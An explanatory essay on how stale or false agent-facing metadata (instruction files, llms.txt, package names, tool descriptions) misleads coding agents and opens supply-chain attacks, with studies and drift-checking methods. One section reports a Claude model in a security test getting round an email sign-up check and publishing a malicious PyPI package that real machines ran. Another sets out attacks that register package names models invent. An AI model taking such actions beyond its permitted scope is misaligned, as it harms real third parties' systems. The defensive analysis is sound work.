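According to 三村, a third party registered the name, so it was neither Clerk nor Hertz's team. OSV, the public vulnerability database that also lists `postmark-mcp`, covers two versions of the package in *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry dated 24 July 2026. Neither the entry nor the news reports name the owner, whose identity remains unknown.

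The package had no working features. Before and after installation, the version that OSV describes in detail ran a script that sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an anonymous web address. OSV calls this a reconnaissance probe. The package resembles the researchers' own test packages, so its owner may have been looking for victims or may have been another researcher. Either way, the owner could have uploaded a more harmful version at any time. The OSV entry doesn't show how many people installed the package, or whether an agent did.

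OSV also labels the package a "typosquat", which usually means a package whose name is a slight misspelling of a popular one. The label doesn't fit here because the name exactly matched the command in Clerk's official documentation, so a user who checked the spelling would have found no mistake.

Clerk has since corrected the instruction. The new command makes `npx` run the program from `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, which Clerk says ensures that it always runs from the company's own package. The old command didn't name that package, although it had existed all along.

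### Is this prompt injection?

In an interview quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, Hertz says this isn't prompt injection, because in a prompt injection somebody deliberately plants malicious instructions. Here a real company writes a harmless instruction in its own documentation, without bad intentions. He says "the danger comes later", when a stranger claims an abandoned package or domain.

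The broadest definition of prompt injection would still cover Clerk's command, but it would also cover every useful installation guide, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to block. Hertz's distinction is more practical because it identifies what the attacker changed. A scanner that searches the guide for malicious text will find none, and a digital signature would correctly confirm that the company wrote it.

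Pinning the guide wouldn't help either, because the text stays the same while the package or domain it refers to gets a new owner.

An attacker could write a guide that names an unregistered package, wait for a collection to accept the guide, and only then register the name. The instruction would be malicious from the start, but it would look like an ordinary mistake to a reviewer.

Hertz also argues that "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising them don't either. This is too strong as a general claim, since Claude Code warned the user about the fake package in about a third of Shmueli's tests. People also make this mistake. A developer who copied Clerk's command without installing the plugin would have run the same code. Agents increase the risk because they read more documentation, can install a package within seconds and often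 work unsupervised.

### Names that models invent

A model can also invent a package name. For *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, which Willison summarised, Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several language models and recorded every nonexistent package they recommended. Some names came up repeatedly. Lanyado registered one of them, `huggingface-cli`, and uploaded a harmless package that was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. The models had used a hyphen to join a real product's name to a plausible ending, but the correct name used square brackets.

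This was in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models invent names. A download count also doesn't show who downloaded the package or why, and automated security scanners download new packages all the time. Hertz's record of the programs behind each installation is better evidence because it can show whether a coding agent or a scanner installed the package.

Attackers now seem to prepare for such mistakes in bulk. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that in an August campaign, attackers uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm in 48 hours, using names that a model might invent. The packages installed one program that gave the attackers remote access to the computer and another that stole data.

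These packages ran their code when a project first loaded them, without using an installation script. Blocking installation scripts would have stopped the package with Clerk's command name from sending its report, but it would not have stopped the packages in this campaign.

A name that a model invents can end up in official documentation. If a company uses a model to write its llms.txt and doesn't check the result, another company's agent may later treat the invented name as official information and use it, even though the agent didn't invent anything itself.

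### When Claude claimed the missing name

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had exploited a false package name during a security test. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic responded by reviewing its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

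The incident with the package involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing company, against a fictional business. From the accounts by Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, and the AI Incident Database, it went as follows:

1. The model found setup instructions for the fictional company's new employees, which told them to install a Python package that nobody had ever published.
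2. It worked out that if it registered the name, the target's computers would download its code automatically.
3. It tried to open an account on the real PyPI. It needed an email address, and the first provider required a phone number. The model tried to get money to buy a number, failed, and then found a free provider that didn't ask for one.
4. It uploaded a malicious package under the missing name.
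5. The package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it.

The real computers were presumably not following the setup instructions, because the company those instructions belonged to didn't exist. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. A package can therefore reach real systems within an hour even if no real document mentions it.

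Like the setup instructions, Anthropic's prompt for the test contained false statements. It told the model that it had no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation, but a configuration mistake made both claims untrue. Anthropic wrote the prompt in good faith, and a model has good reason to trust Anthropic more than any website, but nobody had checked the claims against the network. Sophos, which sells security products, stresses that the model came up with the attack on its own.

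The model may have had clues that the internet was real, such as an email provider that asked for a phone number, but a detailed simulation could include that too. An accurate prompt might not have prevented the attack, since the model's task was to break into a target, but it would have removed one reason to think the attack was harmless.

### Do agents check a name before installing it?

Mythos 5 noticed that the package didn't exist and understood how an attacker could exploit that. A model that can do this could also warn users when a company's guide contains an unclaimed package name. The agents in Hertz's study either didn't make such a check or made one that didn't stop them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mythos 5 was looking for weaknesses while the other agents were trying to finish ordinary work.

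The package attacks in *IssueTrojanBench* and Shmueli's experiment also suggest that agents' checks are unreliable. But those tests measured whether the agent stopped, and they don't show which facts about the package it looked up.

The choice of check matters, because two obvious ones fail when the danger is greatest:

| Check | Nobody owns the name | A stranger owns the name | The company owns the name |
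|---|---|---|---|
| Does the official documentation use this name? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the package exist? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company control the package? | No | No | Yes |

The documentation is the same in all three cases. Checking whether the package exists catches the mistake only while the name is unregistered and the mistake is harmless. Once an attacker registers the name, the check passes. Only checking who controls the package can distinguish an attacker's package from the company's.

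In Clerk's case, an agent could have caught the mistake using the page that misled it. Clerk wrote there that the command came with `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, so a separate package named after the command should have looked odd. The stranger's package also lacked the main file it was supposed to contain. Few cases have this many clues, though, and an attacker who takes over an expired domain could copy the old website exactly.

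### How metadata becomes outdated

Metadata drift is the growing mismatch between a project and its agent-facing metadata, and it can happen without an attacker. On 3 March 2026, Clerk released a version of its software that removed three components and replaced them with one, called `<Show>`. One of the removed components was `<Protect>`, which hid parts of a page from people without permission to see them. An instruction file written in February with the line "Use `<Protect>` for private content" became wrong as soon as the team upgraded, although nobody had edited it.

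The same release made models' training data about Clerk outdated. Clerk now tells readers that an agent's knowledge of the product is "likely out of date" and directs them to three newer documents before they change any code. This is good advice, but an attacker could use the same warning to make an agent distrust its correct knowledge and read a poisoned guide instead.

How much harm an outdated statement does depends largely on what happens when the agent relies on it. Clerk's documentation includes examples that range from a clear error to no warning at all:

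| Outdated or incomplete information | What happens when the agent relies on it |
|---|---|
| "Use `<Protect>`", after the upgrade | An error appears, with a link to the replacement |
| "Use `createRouteMatcher()`", after its deprecation | The code works, and a warning appears once during development |
| The login check covers a folder that no longer exists | No error appears, and the folder looks fully protected |
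| The old fix command, without Clerk's plugin installed | If a stranger owns the name, the stranger's code runs |

The first case causes little trouble because Clerk kept the removed components in the software solely so that they would produce a helpful error. An agent can read the error, follow the link and fix its work.

The third case is more dangerous. Clerk's login check looks only at the folders a developer lists in a settings file. If the list contains a folder that doesn't exist, the check finds no pages there and reports no problems. Clerk warns in its migration guide that the result can look like a fully protected section of the website.

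Suppose the online shop keeps customers' order pages in a folder called `account`, and its instruction file states that an agent can rely on the login check before finishing. A colleague renames the folder to `customers` but doesn't update the check's settings. Later, an agent adds a page with customers' addresses and forgets to require a login. The agent runs the check as instructed, and it passes because it doesn't look in `customers`. The agent then reports that everything is secure.

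Small changes add up when a file makes many claims. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, 22.1% of the tools in the servers' first versions were gone by the latest version. If an instruction file mentioned five of the original tools, and each had the same independent chance of disappearing, the chance that all five still existed would be

(1 − 0.221)⁵ ≈ 0.29

Tools on the same server often disappear together, so the real chance for a file about one server is probably higher. The figure also excludes tools that still exist but now work differently.

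### Whether an instruction file is worth the risk

Outdated statements make it harder to judge whether instruction files help. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant benefit from the files, perhaps because agents could find the same facts in the code. It's also possible that accurate lines helped about as much as outdated ones hurt. An average success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a team should cut redundant lines or correct outdated ones.

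A simple calculation shows how accurate a file has to be. Suppose each true statement that the agent uses saves *s* minutes, each false one costs *c* minutes, and a share *q* of the statements are false. Ignoring the cost of reading the file, it saves time overall only if

(1 − *q*)*s* > *qc*, which means *q* < *s* / (*s* + *c*)

If a true statement saves one minute of searching and a false one wastes nine, the file is useful only if fewer than one statement in ten is false. A wrong test command that produces an error may waste only a minute, so a file could contain several and still be useful. But a wrong package name could give a stranger access to the company's network, and no realistic amount of saved time would make up for that.

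## Keeping agent-facing metadata true to the project

A team can reduce the number of false statements its agents read by updating its metadata whenever the project changes. This takes time, and an outdated line in an instruction file rarely causes a failure that anyone notices, so teams need an incentive to do it.

### Is accuracy a matter of security?

The case for treating synchronisation as security work goes like this:

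1. Agents act on metadata without checking it.
2. Projects change, so true statements become false.
3. Some outdated statements name things that a stranger can claim, such as an abandoned package name.
4. Inaccurate metadata can therefore let a stranger influence an agent, so accuracy is a matter of security as well as quality.

Agents often act on metadata even after seeing evidence against it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code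 to match the file. The project's own tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the model receives the file as an instruction and the code only as tool output.

An outdated line in an instruction file matters less if the task doesn't lead the agent to it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had two Claude models fix bugs in those projects. The agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when the line was a test command, and in 55 of 80 when it was a procedure for adding a component. When the line gave the location of a file that no task needed, they used that location in none of 84 runs.

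Some statements in instruction files become false as the project changes, but many were false when written. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 file and folder paths mentioned in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, and that slightly more than half of those had been wrong from the start. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which, and found that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written.

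If metadata refers to an unregistered package name, a stranger can register it, as Hertz's study showed, but a stranger can't claim a folder in someone else's project. Most outdated paths are therefore a quality problem rather than a security risk.

Inaccurate metadata can also cause security problems without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that, according to its description, asked for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange. The code submitted the order without asking. Another tool was described as converting PDFs on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

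The conclusion therefore holds only for the minority of claims that concern packages, web addresses, safety checks and where data goes. A team with little time should start with these claims.

A perfectly accurate file can still carry a malicious command. Invariant's addition tool really did add two numbers and accept the contents of a file as an input, so synchronisation would not have changed its description. This is a good reason to keep scanners and permission limits, but it doesn't count against the argument that false metadata is one source of harm. Synchronisation can even spread an attack if it copies text automatically. If an attacker adds a command to a comment in the code, a program that builds descriptions from comments will pass it on to the agent.

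### One project, three changes

Suppose a small company publishes Tidecast, an invented Python library for forecasting tides. In January all its metadata is correct. Over the next six months, the team makes three changes:

- It renames its package from `tidecast-client` to `tidecast` and deletes the old package, which frees the old name.
- It moves the forecast tests from `tests/forecast` to `tests/unit/forecast`.
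- It retires its map service, deletes the code and lets the domain `tidecast-maps.example` expire.

Nobody updates the metadata, so by July it contains these errors:

| Place | Claim | What can happen | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | "Run `pytest tests/forecast` after each change" | The agent runs no tests | Run the command and require at least one test to run |
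| Instruction file | "Map code is in `services/maps`" | The agent looks for a missing folder | Check that the path exists |
| llms.txt | "Install with `pip install tidecast-client`" | A customer's agent installs a stranger's package | Compare the package's owner with the company's account |
| llms.txt | A link to a guide on `tidecast-maps.example` | The agent reads whatever the domain's new owner publishes | Check that the company still controls the domain |
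| Tool description | "Returns a tide forecast and a map" | The agent picks the tool to get a map and receives none | Compare the description with the code, or call the tool |

The outdated test command resembles one that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied. The test program couldn't find the folder named in the command and stopped with an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second program that shortens long text. The second program finished without an error, so the computer reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated line, the first check of the bug fix ran no tests.

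The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a team that checks only whether its bugs get fixed wouldn't notice the problem. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, while Claude Haiku 5.5's runs varied too much to show a difference.

The old package name in llms.txt is more dangerous, and Tidecast's developers are less likely to notice it. They install the library under its new name, so any error or password theft happens on a customer's computer.

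### How quickly errors build up

Suppose Tidecast's metadata contains 40 checkable claims, each with a 2% chance per month of becoming false, and nobody corrects them. After six months, the expected number of false claims is

40 × (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ 4.6

If the claims become false independently of one another, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.98²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.992

where 240 is 40 claims times six months.

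The 2% rate is an assumption. Ghimire and Damian provide data for one kind of claim, paths that were correct when written. These became outdated at 0.99 per 100 claims per month, and 39% of those that became outdated were still uncorrected at the end of the study.

| Monthly rate | Source of the rate | False after six months, out of 40 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Assumed | 4.6 | 99% |
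| 0.99% | Paths that became outdated | 2.3 | 91% |
| 0.38% | Paths that became outdated and stayed uncorrected | 0.9 | 60% |

The measured rates may not hold over six months, because the study followed half of the claims for less than two months. Ghimire and Damian conclude that claims go out of date early, typically 20 days after they are written, but the study was too short to catch many later failures.

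The chances in the last column are probably too high, because outdated claims cluster. If the study's 1,151 outdated paths had been spread at random across its projects, about 29% of projects would have had at least one, but only 12% did. Renaming one folder can break several claims at once.

A team could replace the assumed rate with one from its own version history by counting the claims that became false and dividing by the number of months the claims had been in use. It would need separate rates for package names, commands and tool descriptions, and nobody seems to have measured these.

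### Catching changes inside the project

The best time to correct a claim is when the code changes. In Ghimire and Damian's data, most corrections came in the same commit (a recorded set of changes) that changed the code. Claims that weren't corrected then tended to stay wrong, and those still uncorrected at the end of the study had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

Reviewing edits to the instruction file as carefully as code helps with new mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends small edits, because a large generated rewrite makes false claims and contradictions harder to spot. But review can miss lines that have become outdated, because reviewers normally look at the lines that changed. The three lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had survived two, four and 13 later edits of their files. Many files get no edits at all. *A Deterministic Control Plane for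 LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58.45% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit, though half of the files were no more than about four months old.

The review therefore has to start from the code. When a Tidecast developer moves a folder, a program can search the metadata for the old path and block the change until somebody updates the metadata. The search takes almost no computing power, but someone has to deal with false alarms, such as a path that appears only as an example.

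**Running documented commands** is a stronger check. Most teams already run their tests automatically after each change, and the same system can run the commands in the instruction file. It has to treat "no tests ran" as a failure, or it will make the same mistake as the agents. Some commands, such as one that publishes a release, aren't safe to run as a check. Installation commands can also be dangerous because, if a stranger has claimed `tidecast-client`, testing the command that installs it will run the stranger's code on the company's machine. The team should check who owns the package first.

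**Generating descriptions from code** removes some manual copying. MCP's Python software development kit can take a tool's description from its docstring, a note that a programmer writes inside the function. This keeps the description next to the code, but the docstring can be wrong. Tidecast's would still wrongly mention a map. Programmers also leave docstrings out, which Shi and colleagues suggest is one reason 11.3% of the tools they collected had no description.

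Bernstein, a program for teams that use several coding agents, generates a whole AGENTS.md from sources such as the project's package file and the first paragraph of its README. It then makes matching versions for the other agents. Tidecast's new package name would reach every file this way, but so would any mistake in the README. Developers still have to document the project's peculiarities by hand.

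**Tying text to code** is a compromise between the two. VeriContext, which its developer introduced in *Show*, a post on OpenAI's forum, stores a hash of each piece of code that a document refers to. If the code changes, the check fails until somebody updates the document. Like hash pinning, this detects changes rather than false statements, so even a change to the code's spacing could make the check fail.

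### Packages and domains outside the project

A claim can also become false or dangerous without any change to the project, for example when a domain expires or a stranger registers an unclaimed name. No commit triggers a check in these cases, so the team has to run one on a schedule.

The check has to establish who controls each package and domain, since a package can exist and still belong to a stranger. To check its own packages, Tidecast needs an up-to-date list of the accounts and domains it owns. For other companies' packages, somebody has to find the official source and compare the package against it. Heaton estimates that a company can check its own llms.txt files in ten minutes and that looking up an unfamiliar package takes thirty seconds. Ten minutes seems realistic for a short file, but some companies publish their entire documentation in llms-full.txt.

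Even a daily check could come too late, because the first installation in Hertz's study came within an hour. Defensive registration avoids the delay by having the company hold every name it has published. Tidecast could have kept `tidecast-client` and released a final version that only directed users to `tidecast`. This would also protect people who find the old name in a copied guide or get it from a model's training data, which the company can't correct.

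The company then has to renew its old domains and secure the accounts that hold its old packages, possibly for years. It can't register every misspelling or every name that a model might invent, and some package collections object to people holding unused names. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful installations defensive registration prevents. But keeping a name that the company has already published has a clear benefit, because a stranger can't register it while the company holds it.

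### Owners, expiry dates and shorter files

Someone has to act when a check fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason for existing, an outcome it should affect, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. The developer who maintains Tidecast's tests could own the test command, and any change to the tests folder could trigger a review. Assigning owners also makes it easier to notice a line that nobody remembers adding.

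In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) gives a rare estimate of how long this maintenance takes. Working alone on a program of 108,000 lines, he maintained about 26,000 lines of instructions and documentation for his agents. He spent about five minutes on updates in each session that affected a document and reviewed everything every two weeks, which took one or two hours a week in total. Outdated documents still misled his agents at least twice. Most projects have far less text to maintain, but they also have more people who can change the code without telling each other.

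A team can also date its claims and let them expire unless somebody confirms them. If Tidecast's 40 claims expire every 90 days, the team has to confirm claims about 160 times a year, which takes less than three hours at a minute each. But people who keep finding the claims true may start confirming them without reading them.

Expired claims should prompt a check rather than automatic deletion. When Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the outdated test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In the project with the outdated procedure, agents never went to the old folder when the line was corrected, but they still did in 20 of 80 runs when it was deleted, apparently guessing the location from how the code was organised.

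Metadata with fewer claims takes less work to keep accurate. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) recommends instructions that are short, current, free of contradictions and tied to something the agent can run. If Tidecast made ten claims instead of 40, at the same assumed rate of 2%, it could expect 1.1 false claims after six months instead of 4.6. The chance of at least one false claim would still be 70%.

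Having no file at all may be worse. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after teams adopted coding agents, code quality fell about half as much in projects with basic AI configuration, often a few pages of text, as in projects without it. This may be because careful teams are more likely to write such files, and the study didn't check whether the files were accurate. A sensible compromise is to keep the lines agents need for most tasks, such as the test command, and delete descriptions of things they can easily find.

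### How well drift detectors work

Researchers have tested several programs that compare metadata with code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used DOCER, an existing checker for READMEs, to find names in instruction files that were in the code when the file was first added but have since disappeared. It flagged at least one such name in 23% of 356 projects. Ghimire and Damian built separate checkers for paths and for rules about which parts of a program may use which, and Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker for MCP tools.

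| Tool | What it checks | Real errors among the alarms people reviewed | Errors among the items it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOCER | Names in instruction files | 32 of 50 | Not reported |
| Path checker | Paths in instruction files | 76 of 180 | 1 of 100 |
| Rule checker | Rules about the structure of the code | 33 of 51 | 5 of 40 |
| DCIChecker | MCP tool descriptions | 192 of 200 | 5 of 200 |

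The path checker's false alarms included example paths and files that the program creates when it runs. DOCER also mistook ordinary English words for names in the code. By design, DOCER can't find a claim that was wrong from the start, as over half of the wrong paths in Ghimire and Damian's study were.

DCIChecker uses a language model because looking up names isn't enough to compare prose with code. It gathers the tool's code and prompts the model with two separate questions, whether the description matches the code and whether it conflicts with the code. If the answers contradict each other, the model is used again to compare them and produce a final answer. In the test on real tools, the first question alone found only 47% of the mismatches, while the second found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false.

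Shi and colleagues report that the full DCIChecker method caught 97.5% of mismatches, but this figure is probably too high for real use. They reviewed equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools, 200 of each, while their full collection had about eight unflagged tools for every flagged one. If DCIChecker missed mismatches in 5 of every 200 unflagged tools, it missed about 378 across all 15,123 and caught about 1,831. That is a detection rate of 83%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. DCIChecker also needs the server's code, so a company can use it on its own tools but usually not on someone else's remote server.

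*DocPrism* (2025) shows why a team shouldn't simply ask a model to look for mistakes. With standard prompts, a model flagged 98% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, largely because it treated every missing detail as an error. DocPrism's method reduced this to 14%. It also raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, from 0.22 to 0.77 out of 1.

Several tools that developers can already install seem to have no test results, including VeriContext and agents-lint. Agents-lint looks for missing paths and commands. In the example on its website, *Your AGENTS.md is probably lying*, a file scores 78 out of 100 because it has no section on testing, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the file is false. The documentation for spec-drift, a checker for the Rust programming language, classifies looking up names and compiling examples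 as deterministic checks, and comparisons by a language model as experimental. Vasilopoulos wrote a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its documentation hasn't, but he didn't measure how well it works.

### Checking a claim before acting on it

An agent can also check metadata before relying on it, which helps when the publisher hasn't kept it accurate. To test this, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

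In all 40 projects, however, the code was right and the file was outdated. Real instruction files also contain goals that the code hasn't reached yet. In one project that Ghimire and Damian studied, the instruction file told agents not to use a library because the team was removing it, but the code still imported it 132 times. An agent that always follows the existing code would add more uses of the library. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals, so that agents and colleagues can tell them from descriptions of the current code. *ContextCov* (2026) turns rules in instruction files into automatic checks on the code, and it would need the same information to avoid flagging every old use.

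An agent also can't use existing code to verify claims about the outside world. Before installing `tidecast-client`, it would have to look up the package's owner and check whether the same owner publishes the company's other packages. If the owners differ, it should ask the user before installing anything. An agent can't read a remote tool's code, and calling the tool to see what it does may itself cause harm. Shi and colleagues therefore want registries to check descriptions against code before they list a server.

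An agent that discovers a false claim may leave it in place for the next agent to read. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, agents that had used an outdated path found the right one in 130 of 133 runs, usually within a few steps. They mentioned the mismatch in their final report in only 21 of those runs, and no agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, though nobody had asked them to. In Xu and Wu's study, the added sentence asked for a report, and in every run both agents listed the conflicts they found, which the file's owner could then correct.
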